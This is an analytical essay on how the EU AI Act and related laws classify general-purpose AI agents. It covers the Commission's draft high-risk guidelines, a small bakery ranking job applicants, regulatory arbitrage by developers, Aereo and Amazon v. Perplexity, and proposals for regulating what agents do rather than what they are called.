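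Annex III leaves out some uses with a lot of money at stake. It includes assessing creditworthiness, because a bad score can keep a person from getting a mortgage. But the draft guidelines don't treat buying shares and other securities as an essential service, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). An agent that puts its user's £20,000 into an unsuitable fund therefore falls outside the list.

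Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, also classifies it before launch, and in most cases no authority has to approve the classification. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose.

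Leaving the last word to a person doesn't change the classification. The European Commission reasons that human involvement affects neither what a system is for nor the area in which people will use it. A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does no more than one of these:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human judgement
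- prepare material for an assessment that a person will make.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means evaluating them automatically from their personal data.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and declare how accurate it is.

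### The draft rule for general-purpose systems

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers everything a provider publishes or signs about its system, from the technical documentation to the advertising. If those materials present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the provider will be taken to intend those uses too, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the presentation promotes the excluded use, for example if the terms of service ban recruitment but the website shows a manager sorting CVs with the agent. American medical device regulators also look beyond a company's disclaimer for evidence of what it intends.

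The guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There is a good argument for the Commission's reading, though. A company that advertises a product as able to do anything has, in a fair sense, told its customers what the product is for. Without this reading, the most capable systems would fall outside the strict tier because their makers had described them vaguely.

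But Article 3(12) refers to uses that the provider has *specified*, and a provider doesn't specify hiring in a brochure that never mentions it. Paragraph 12 also relies partly on what is foreseeable, which the Act treats separately from intended purpose.

The Omnibus strengthens this objection. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a system if making such images is its intended purpose, or if its design makes them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators evidently knew how to put a foreseeability test alongside a purpose test, but they did not put one in Article 6. A provider challenging paragraph 12 in court would probably start with that difference. However, the Court of Justice often interprets EU laws in light of their aims, which here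 include protecting fundamental rights.

The test for the ban on sexual images includes the system's safeguards, so a provider can't escape the ban just by changing its paperwork. Paragraph 12 covers only descriptions of the system. If a developer clearly excludes hiring in every document, the draft does not expressly require the agent to refuse when a user asks it to rank applicants.

Law firms noted the draft's broad reach. DLA Piper thinks it effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and that the conditions for avoiding this presumption "may set a high bar". SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* finds that some of the draft's principles significantly broaden the high-risk rules. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk under EU AI Act* (2026) infers from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission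 intends to apply those rules broadly. Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work for the non-profit The Future Society, welcomed the draft's "much-needed clarity".

The Commission extended the deadline for comments on the draft from 23 June to 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, predicted a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out yet. The draft still has some practical weight because it is the best available evidence of how supervisors will read the Act. PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) says supervisors will certainly take it into account.

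### A bakery ranks ten applicants

Suppose a small bakery receives ten job applications. The owner uploads them to a general-purpose agent and types, "Rank these from best to worst."

Ranking job applicants is one of the clearest high-risk uses. Annex III lists AI for recruitment and selection, and McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the draft guidelines' high-risk examples include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. Although the owner intends to choose for herself, the system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Article 6(3) exemption is unavailable because ranking people on their work histories is profiling.

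The bakery is a deployer, the Act's term for a party that uses a system under its own authority. Someone who uses an agent only for private purposes, such as managing her own savings, is not a deployer and has no duties. Whether the bakery is also the provider depends on how the developer has presented the agent.

| How the agent reached the bakery | Provider of the high-risk system | The bakery's role |
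|---|---|---|
| As a general agent, with no consistent exclusion of hiring | The agent's developer | Deployer |
| As a general agent, with hiring excluded in all materials | Probably the bakery | Provider and deployer |
| Inside another company's recruitment product | The recruitment company | Deployer |

If the developer has not consistently excluded hiring as a use, the draft treats the agent as high-risk from the start, and the developer has the heavier duties. The bakery must follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and stop using the agent if a serious risk appears. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make the decision.

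The bakery's position is much worse if the developer has properly excluded hiring from the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The owner may have done this by typing one sentence. She would then have the same duties as a company that makes recruitment software, and would have to document and assess a system whose inner workings she has never seen.

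DLA Piper suggests that this is the usual result for multi-purpose tools, because the user, not the developer, determines the specific use. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 12, because this part of Article 25 applies only to systems that are not already high-risk, and under paragraph 12 a broadly marketed agent already is. It's also debatable whether giving a system one prompt "modifies" its intended purpose or merely departs from it. A court might reasonably distinguish a company that adopts an agent as its regular recruitment tool from an owner who uses it once. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

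The Omnibus rewrote the part of Article 25 on how the original developer must help a new provider. When someone else takes over as provider of a specific system, the original developer gives up that role but must still cooperate. It has to supply adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and how the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. A developer that refuses now risks a fine.

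The bakery would benefit from that help but probably can't get it. The developer doesn't have to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, and a developer that has excluded high-risk uses in all its materials will almost certainly have done so. Much the same statement therefore makes the bakery the provider and removes its right to assistance. The exemption makes sense for the developer, which should not have to support a use it has forbidden. For the ten applicants, however, it means that the heaviest duties fall on the business least able to carry them out.

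The exemption depends on the tasks the provider intends the system to perform, not on what one customer asks for. If the owner had only asked the agent to copy names and dates from the CVs into a spreadsheet, that would have been the sort of task the draft calls procedural. But a general agent that is high-risk because it can rank applicants seems to remain high-risk while it fills in spreadsheets or writes a birthday message.

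The draft is better on agents that divide up the work. One agent might read the CVs, another score them and a third write the shortlist, and each could look harmless alone. Under the draft, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting the job among them.

Two authorities might have to investigate the bakery's ranking. Under the Omnibus, only the AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online search engine. If the agent were ChatGPT, OpenAI would answer to the AI Office on both grounds, while the bakery would answer to a national authority. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act therefore helps determine who enforces the AI Act against OpenAI.

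### The high-risk duties start in December 2027

None of the high-risk duties apply to the bakery or the developer yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Omnibus postponed them:

| Route to high-risk status | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

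Legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that explain how to comply and the national enforcement authorities were late. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on a later decision that standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that companies received the rigorous guidance they had been asking for just as the deadlines moved. Until December 2027, the applicants have to rely on other laws, mainly those on discrimination and data protection.

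Even after that, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption is easier to apply to a machine that leaves the factory in its final form than to an online agent whose developer replaces the model, adds tools and rewrites the instructions several times a year. One of those changes will probably be significant enough to end the exemption, but someone has to determine which one. A company that runs an unchanged agent on its own computers could remain exempt for years.

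### Bounded systems, stable risks and fixed roles

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt trace problems like these to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a definite role. They call this approach artefact-centric regulation because it governs the system as supplied more than what it later does.

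The bakery's agent fits all three assumptions poorly. Its boundaries are unclear if it sends the applications to another company's background-checking agent. Its risks change when the owner goes from asking about flour prices to asking about applicants. A single request may also change her role from deployer to provider.

The same mismatch affects the duties themselves. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, and the provider must declare how it measures accuracy. That works for software that reads number plates, because each answer is right or wrong. But there may be no correct way to rank ten bakers applying for a job if one is experienced and another is cheerful and available at 4 a.m. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, such as a "stop" button, but stopping it doesn't recall the nine rejection emails it has already sent. Gardhouse and colleagues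 add that providers must design ways for people to oversee a system, while the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to implement complex ones.

The paper's opening example is a small shop in Anthropic's office that the company's model Claude ran in 2025. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and once offered to deliver goods in person. A later version did better there, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. Newer models are stronger, so the example is a poor guide to how reliable agents are now, but it shows how damage can build up over weeks of small decisions, none of which would look alarming in a test before launch. Running a shop is not a use listed in Annex III, so the Act's accuracy duties would not have applied to an agent built only for that.

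In a March 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. That share may be smaller today, because the study came before legislators agreed on the Act's final text and long before the draft guidelines. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as an agent that trains a company's own staff, which may or may not count as vocational education.

### How far the Act already covers conduct

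Nannini and colleagues are more confident in the existing Act. They defend its functional, technology-neutral definition of an AI system and argue that it already addresses the particular risks of agents in principle. They advise providers to start by listing what an agent does to the outside world rather than classifying its architecture.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Act missed agents altogether, but a weaker one to Gardhouse and colleagues, who accept that most agents are AI systems. The neutral definition only brings an agent within the Act's scope. Whether serious duties then apply depends on the agent's intended purpose, and the provider still has a great deal of control over how it describes that purpose.

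The model-level rules are a stronger reply because they don't depend on a purpose. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties. Under the Code, they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test a model with tools and over sequences of actions, as it would work inside an agent, and keep monitoring it after release. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. They also say that complying with the Code creates a legal presumption that a developer has met the Act's requirements. The Omnibus's recitals contradict this, although developers can still rely on the Code to show that they comply.

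So the Act does govern some of what agents do, and it doesn't treat their risks as fixed at launch. But the Code deals with society-wide dangers. It doesn't cover an agent that marks down an applicant for a gap in her CV, even if the agent does the same in thousands of small businesses, unless the developer chooses to identify the pattern as a systemic risk. The Code mentions safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but leaves each developer to judge which are appropriate.

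The two groups disagree most about what follows when an agent can't meet the high-risk requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues take this as evidence that the requirements are a poor fit for agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply, which implies that its provider should not sell it for high-risk uses. That seems right for a dedicated recruitment agent, because applicants should not bear the risk when a company can't tell how its product's treatment of them has changed since the last test.

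The same conclusion has much harsher effects when combined with paragraph 12, under which a broadly marketed agent is high-risk for every customer. If such an agent's behaviour drifted in ways that could not be traced, its developer could not lawfully put it on the EU market from December 2027, even for people who only want help with spreadsheets. The developer's easiest way to keep selling it would be to exclude hiring and every other high-risk use in all its materials. A bakery that then asked the agent to rank job applicants might become its provider.

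## How classification shapes what developers build

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a developer may be able to avoid most of the AI Act's duties by excluding hiring from every document about its agent, without changing the software. Legal categories give developers many such reasons to change a product, or just its description. Some of these changes make agents safer, while others mostly make it harder to find anyone responsible when an agent goes wrong.

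### Why designs stop just short of the line

Legal categories usually impose their duties all at once. A service that lists funds has few duties, but if it names one as the best for a user, it can take on all the duties of an adviser. The AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, is just as sharp, even though a model slightly below it may be equally capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that the measure is imperfect but explains that it appeals because authorities can easily identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. The drawback is that developers also know exactly how much training they can do without crossing the threshold.

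Suppose a developer is deciding how far its assistant should go in helping people invest. Let V be the yearly value of a version of the product and D the yearly cost of the duties that come with a licence. Without a licence, there is a chance p that a regulator or court will decide the developer needed one, which would cost it F in fines, refunds and legal fees. The developer earns V − D with a licence and can expect V − pF without one.

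The figures in this table are invented and are in millions of pounds a year. The licence costs 1.5 and covers both advice and trading. A finding of misclassification costs 4.

| Version | V | p | Without a licence (V − pF) | With a licence (V − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: describes how funds work | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Cost table: lists funds by price | 2.0 | 5% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Matching list: shows funds that fit the user's preferences | 2.6 | 10% | **2.2** | 1.1 |
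| Recommendation: names the best fund for the user | 3.0 | 80% | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Purchase: names the fund and buys it | 3.5 | 90% | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The developer keeps the most, 2.2, by offering the matching list without a licence. Naming a fund would add 0.4 to the product's value but leave the developer with at most 1.5.

The model also predicts that products will cluster just short of the line or well past it, with few in between. A developer that has paid for the licence has no reason to stop at a recommendation, because the purchase feature adds 0.5 and brings no further duties.

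The choice depends heavily on the price of the licence and on enforcement. If the licence cost only 0.75, the developer would take it and build the purchase version, which would then earn 2.75. If regulators caught a tenth as many offenders, the same version would be worth about 3.1 without a licence, and the developer would do best to build it unlicensed. The calculation leaves out whether the user ends up in a good fund. Real developers also care about their reputations and their users, and because they can only guess at p, nervous ones will stay well short of the legal boundary.

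Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply similar reasoning to the AI Act. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs, which gives companies a reason to avoid the Act's duties. Fines for the most serious breaches reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, so companies also have a reason to avoid those duties without breaking the letter of the Act.

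Legal scholars call this regulatory arbitrage. The law professor Victor Fleischer, quoted in Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019), defines it as exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". Categorical arbitrage moves an activity into a different legal category, and jurisdictional arbitrage moves it under a different country's law. Neither practice is new. Yew and colleagues mention a small 2001 vehicle that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck because American environmental rules were less strict for trucks than for passenger cars.

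Almost any product decision reduces some legal duty, so a reduced duty does not by itself show arbitrage. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation so far of companies engaging in arbitrage under the AI Act, and they rely on examples from other fields. Good evidence of motive would be a company's own explanation, a lawsuit over the classification, or a design with no other sensible purpose. A design that is also cheaper or easier to build is consistent with the motive but does not establish it.

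### Disclaimers and terms of use

In October 2025 OpenAI barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Although some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on legal advice, ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked, and OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaves, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025).

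Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI meant to shift responsibility to its users. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* also describes the change as an attempt to limit liability. These are outsiders' opinions, and OpenAI did not respond when asked about its intent. The mismatch between the terms and the product is better evidence, because a rule that ChatGPT helps users break can do little except shift blame to them.

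The version in force since 20 November 2026 makes that reading less convincing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) now applies the ban to people "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. A start-up that sells an unsupervised legal chatbot built on OpenAI's models still breaks this rule, but a user who asks ChatGPT to draft a claim against her own bank no longer seems to, so OpenAI has given up some of the protection the lawyers described.

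OpenAI also prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include employment, education, migration, critical infrastructure and "product safety components". The list is close enough to the AI Act's that OpenAI's lawyers probably had the Act in mind. But the clause still allows people to use the agent for hiring if someone reviews the result, so it would not by itself keep an agent out of the high-risk tier under the Commission's draft.

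A disclaimer is more persuasive when the product matches it. LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents online, says at the start of its terms that it is not a law firm. South Carolina's Supreme Court found in 2014 that the company was not practising law without a licence, but the court based that finding on how the software helped customers complete forms with their own information.

### Features left out

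Features that nobody builds leave little evidence. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them. The possible reasons it gives include the AI Act's high-risk duties, fear of lawsuits, and uncertainty about what new rules mean.

Authorised financial firms in Britain told the Mills Review that they cannot give customers the kind of personal help a general-purpose assistant gives. This is fairly direct evidence because the firms described the constraint themselves, although they also stood to gain from a change in the rules.

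Developers can leave out a feature for reasons unrelated to legal classification. The AI law firm Garfield left out case law because of the risk of invented citations, but an outsider could easily think the company was trying to avoid giving legal advice.

### Splitting a service between companies

Many duties attach to a role, so a company can reduce its duties by arguing that someone else fills that role. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft, which deflected responsibility for telling students about their data by arguing that the school was the "controller", the data-protection term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A school may well have chosen the software, but it is unlikely to know as much as Microsoft about what happens on Microsoft's servers.

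The AI Act creates a similar temptation, because a customer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take over as its provider. Yew and colleagues warn that this gives developers a reason to be "unimaginative" about how people might use their systems.

American brokerages divide the work further when they let customers use their own AI agents but disclaim any supervision of them. This arrangement may be meant to leave nobody in the adviser's role, but it isn't proof of that intent, because AI developers and brokers were already separate businesses. Betterment also separates its adviser from its broker, but it registered both, so its customers can find someone responsible for each job.

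### The user's device as the point of contact

Law firms responded to *Amazon v. Perplexity* with advice on how to design agents. The Ninth Circuit held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, largely because only the user's browser contacted them. Three days later, Wilson Sonsini advised companies that operate agents to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their agents visit. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) said that hacking claims are less likely if the user's device remains the point of contact. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warned that agents that don't relay traffic through the user's computer will carry more risk.

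All of them added that developers should not rely too heavily on the ruling. Ropes & Gray noted that the ruling is not a safe harbour.

The advice is evidence of what developers now have a reason to build, but it doesn't show that they have built it. It can't explain why Comet runs on the user's computer, because Perplexity released Comet before the lawsuit and most browsers run there anyway. Perplexity's refusal to label the Assistant's visits is better evidence of motive, but Perplexity probably wanted to get past Amazon's blocks rather than stay outside a statute.

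The Comet browser runs on the user's device but sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity gets the legal advantage of local software without giving the user all of its privacy. In other products, the developer can get this advantage while protecting privacy. Yew and colleagues note that a company may avoid being a controller by using privacy-preserving techniques to process personal data on people's own devices.

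Where the browser runs also matters under some laws but not others. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent's high-risk status under the AI Act depends on the field it is used in, not on its architecture. An agent that ranks job applicants is equally high-risk whether its browser runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

*Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) suggests that retailers expressly prohibit automated agents in their terms, improve their bot detection and keep evidence of circumvention. A developer could therefore follow all of its own lawyers' advice and still have its agent blocked at the login page.

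### Aereo's antennas

A design built around the wording of a statute can fail if judges care more about the statute's purpose. Aereo, an American company, let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee. It had no licence from the copyright owners, who have the exclusive right to perform their works "publicly".

Aereo tried to make every transmission private. It filled a warehouse with thousands of dime-sized antennas. When a subscriber chose a programme, a server assigned her an antenna that nobody else could use until the programme ended. The system then saved a separate copy in her own folder and streamed it only to her, even if another subscriber was watching the same programme.

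In this case the design is good evidence of motive. One large antenna could have served everybody, so the duplication seems to have had no purpose except to fit copyright law. Petruska (2018) calls the system "designed seemingly to avoid copyright infringement".

A federal appeals court in New York accepted that each of Aereo's streams was a private transmission, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the company six to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014).

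Justice Breyer's majority opinion reasoned that Aereo was doing essentially what early cable companies had done when they received broadcasts and carried them by wire to people's homes. The Court had held in 1968 and 1974 that those companies did not "perform" the programmes, and Congress changed the Copyright Act in 1976 largely to reject those decisions. The majority considered Aereo's antennas part of the "behind-the-scenes way" it delivered television, which made no real difference to subscribers or broadcasters. It also asked why, if the antennas were enough to escape the law, cable companies couldn't adopt the same technology and escape it too.

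Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that subscribers chose what to watch and Aereo only supplied the equipment, like a copy shop that also gives its customers a library card. He agreed that Aereo's conduct probably ought not to be allowed, but he thought the majority had invented a crude "looks-like-cable-TV" test. He wrote that good lawyers are supposed to find and exploit loopholes, and that Congress is supposed to close them. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Uses The Bizarre 'Looks Like A Cable Duck' Test* similarly criticizes the majority for dismissing the careful steps Aereo took to comply. The criticism is reasonable because a company that follows the words of a statute should be able to predict the result.

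Perplexity has so far won by arguing that the user acts and the company merely supplies a tool, much the same argument that Aereo lost with. The outcomes differ for good reasons. Aereo ran its equipment in its own warehouse, and Congress had already rewritten the law to cover businesses like it. In Perplexity's case, the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a criminal statute about entering computers, so the route the data took was at least relevant.

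But Amazon could make some use of *Aereo*. A shopper gets the same paper towels, and Amazon gets much the same order, whether the agent's browser runs on her laptop or on the developer's servers. In that case, the Supreme Court gave no weight to a difference that was "invisible to subscriber and broadcaster alike". A developer that moved its browser onto users' devices only for legal reasons, making its product slower or less reliable, would look uncomfortably like Aereo. However, the majority limited its decision, saying that a user's part in operating the equipment may well matter for other kinds of service.

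### Counting users by function

Companies near the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users have a reason to count those users carefully. Zalando, an online shop that sells both its own products and those of outside sellers, claimed that only about 30 million of its users should count. It based that figure on the value of sales under its programme for outside sellers.

In September 2025 the EU's General Court accepted half of this argument. It held that Zalando is an online platform for outside sellers' products but not for the products it sells itself, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. But Zalando could not tell which of its more than 83 million users had seen information from outside sellers, so the Commission was entitled to count them all, Euronews (2025) reported. Zalando told RTÉ that it would appeal.

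Zalando clearly wanted to avoid the designation, since it sued to escape it, but it was disputing a user count and hadn't redesigned its shop. If the judgment survives the appeal, it could influence how other companies design their products. A company may have to count all its users unless it can separate out those who use the regulated function, which may keep it below the threshold. Companies therefore have a reason to record who uses which function, or to put the functions in separate apps.

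OpenAI says it calculated the number of ChatGPT search users solely to comply with the DSA. This is weak evidence of arbitrage, since the law requires that count and the total is far above the threshold anyway. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that OpenAI gives no figure for custom GPTs. That omission may matter more, because without the figure outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT would also pass the threshold as a platform.

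### Limits by country

Companies can also change which country's rules apply. Shortly before the EU's data-protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, not its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman treats this as an attempt to reduce Facebook's exposure to European privacy law, and the timing strongly supports that reading.

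OpenAI left Britain and the European Economic Area out of ChatGPT Health's first launch. It may have wanted to avoid European medical device law, but concerns about data protection or an ordinary staged launch would explain the decision equally well. *To Build or Not to Build* uses the term "regulatory flight" for choosing not to develop a technology in places with stricter rules. People in those places avoid the technology's risks but also go without its benefits.

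Moving servers out of a state doesn't always avoid that state's law. In a case about an Illinois law on biometric data, Google argued that the law should not apply because the relevant conduct happened on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the judge refused to dismiss the case and focused on the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

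### When these incentives help users

A developer's motive is a poor guide to whether users benefit. The incentive to avoid a legal duty works well when the easiest way to avoid it is to remove the danger that justified it. For example, a developer that refuses commission on trades to avoid looking like a broker also has less reason to recommend bad trades. An agent that shows the amount and the payee, then waits for approval, leaves the decision with the user and gives her a chance to catch a mistake. Clear limits also help, because a user who knows that the agent will compare funds but won't choose one knows that the choice is still hers.

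Users are worse off when the easiest way for a developer to avoid the duty leaves the danger in place. In the invented example, the matching list might include a fund that is far too risky for money the user needs next spring. The assistant could have warned her, but a warning about a particular fund starts to look like advice, so the developer has a reason to keep the answer vague.

Approval can also become a formality. Yew and colleagues describe "human veneers", people whom a company adds to a system so that it seems less autonomous and may fall outside the AI Act. They may not make the system safer, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice and repeat its mistakes. A user who sees a confirmation screen forty times a day will probably approve each request without checking it.

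The most troubling incentive is to monitor agents less. As ZwillGen notes, the Perplexity ruling left room for a different result if a developer has more control over its agent, and supervision is a kind of control. A developer that checks every order on its servers and stops the strange ones protects users, but it also gives Amazon evidence that the developer is the one acting. Checking nothing strengthens the developer's legal argument but makes the agent more dangerous. Judges could solve this by treating checks that stop an agent differently from instructions that steer it, but developers can't yet count on that.

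Splitting a service between companies makes it harder for users to get redress. If a customer's agent misreads her instructions and buys the wrong fund, the developer can point out that she chose to connect the agent to her account, the broker can point to its disclaimer, and each may be right about its own role.

### The case for arbitrage, and its limits

A company can lawfully stay outside a legal category, and legislators often wanted that result. A company that doesn't want an adviser's duties, for example, should not give advice.

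Some scholars also defend arbitrage. Pollman cites Jordan Barry's argument that it exists only where regulations fail to reflect economic reality, which would make each case a sign of a badly drawn rule. Kristelia García adds that arbitrage can alert legislators that they are treating similar businesses differently. It can also produce useful inventions. Dan Burk gives the example of crops that seed companies developed with older mutation techniques to avoid strict rules on genetic modification.

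Barry's argument fits British financial advice well, where the rules let an unlicensed chatbot give more personal answers than a licensed firm can. It fits Aereo less well, because Congress had deliberately brought services like cable television under copyright law, and Aereo's antennas exposed a weakness in the law's wording rather than in that decision.

García acknowledges that arbitrage can frustrate a law's purpose and put companies that follow the rules at a disadvantage. Arbitrage also favours companies that can pay for legal advice. A large AI developer can hire a law firm to decide where its browser should run, but the bakery with ten job applicants probably can't hire one to find out whether it has become a provider.

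Pollman argues that companies don't do more of this partly because they need "social licence", the public's acceptance of a business. Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors, which helped it undercut taxis. After a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused in 2017 to renew Uber's licence. One reason was Greyball, a tool that Uber companies had used elsewhere to evade enforcement. Uber won the licence back in 2018 after agreeing to conditions that included new leadership in London and a system for reporting alleged crimes.

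Pollman points out that this kind of pressure requires the public to see what a company is doing. Newspapers could report on Greyball, and people could stop using the app. The public would find it much harder to see that an agent's developer left out a safety check because the check might count as control. Lawsuits could reveal more, since American plaintiffs can demand the emails in which engineers discussed a design, although the lawyers' own advice would usually stay confidential.

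## Regulating what an agent does instead of what it is called

Under function-based regulation, a duty begins when a system does something in a particular interaction, such as recommending a fund or sending a payment, whatever the company calls the product. The main attraction of this approach is that it gives developers little reason to manage their products' labels.

A function-based rule must meet two conditions. First, the duties it imposes must stay the same if the developer renames its agent and rewrites the marketing, which excludes the AI Act's test of intended purpose. Second, those duties must depend on the interaction, not on the service as a whole. The Commission's classification of ChatGPT as a search engine fails the second condition because, although it is based on what ChatGPT can do, it applies to the service even while a user is talking about her divorce.

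### Acts, activities and relationships

The narrowest version of this approach attaches a duty to a single act. When a customer sends a payment online, an EU bank must usually check two independent factors, and its duty ends once it has done so. British consumer law also regulates conduct. According to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, the Competition and Markets Authority starts from the position that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision or leaves it to a bot.

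That position can be hard to apply because many consumer rules were written for human readers. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026) points out that advertising and disclosure rules rest on the assumption that a person is deliberating at some point in the transaction. If only an agent reads the notice about a fee, the shop may comply with the rule without informing anyone.

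Financial regulators use a broader version, "same activity, same risk, same regulation". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, applied it to crypto-assets in 2023. The risk must match as well as the activity, which is easy to forget. An AI assistant and a human adviser who recommend the same fund perform the same activity, but a careless adviser harms a few hundred clients, while a fault in a model could send millions of people the same bad recommendation in a day. The principle usually leads to a licence requirement, but it could also justify stricter rules for the developer, or lighter ones for a tool that has no access to anybody's money.

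The broadest version attaches duties to a relationship. A solicitor owes a client the same loyalty whether she is drafting his will or handling his house purchase. Similarly, a developer whose agent acts for a user could owe that user loyalty and reasonable care in everything the agent does for them, and nobody would have to decide when searching turned into advice. The disadvantage is vagueness, since an engineer knows how to implement "pay only approved payees" but has to guess what "be loyal" requires.

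### Starting from a list of actions

Nannini and colleagues show how far a company can get with the act-by-act approach under existing EU law. They want the provider to list every external action its agent can take, the data it touches, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. The provider then asks four questions about each tool:

- Does it process personal data? If so, data-protection law applies.
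- Does it work with a connected product, such as a smart meter? If so, the Data Act may give the user rights over the data.
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform? If so, the Digital Services Act may apply.
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance? If so, that sector's rules apply too.

Suppose the agent with the £20,000 is in an EU country instead. Its search tool processes personal data if the query mentions the user's salary. Its payment tool also processes personal data, and it operates in a regulated sector. If the agent reads her inbox to find old bank letters, separate rules on the confidentiality of communications apply.

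The list can guide engineering as well as legal advice. An assistant that only sorts email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them, and the developer should enforce that limit outside the model, where the model's output can't override it. Nannini and colleagues would also vary human oversight by action. If every payment needs approval, a routine bill gets the same review as a large transfer to a suspicious account, which wastes attention on the bill and may mean the transfer gets too little.

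The method needs no new statute or regulator, since each authority would go on enforcing its own law. But the four questions are about tools, and an agent can write "put it in this fund" without using one. A provider that listed only the agent's calls to other software would record the transfer but miss the advice that led to it, so the list also has to include what the agent tells people.

The legal map can also be wrong or out of date. In one of the paper's examples, a client loses money after a financial agent relies on stale data. The paper assigns the case to the revised Product Liability Directive, which doesn't cover purely financial loss. Some agents also find new tools while running. The companies behind those tools have almost no duties under the AI Act, and the agent's provider can't sign an agreement in advance with a company it doesn't yet know about.

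More basically, mapping existing duties doesn't create a duty where none exists. Nannini and colleagues find that no EU safety regime requires a standalone agent outside the high-risk tier to avoid harming people in normal use. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to such an agent if it is software the user installs, but it covers only the agent's security against attack.

### Managing risks that nobody can list in advance

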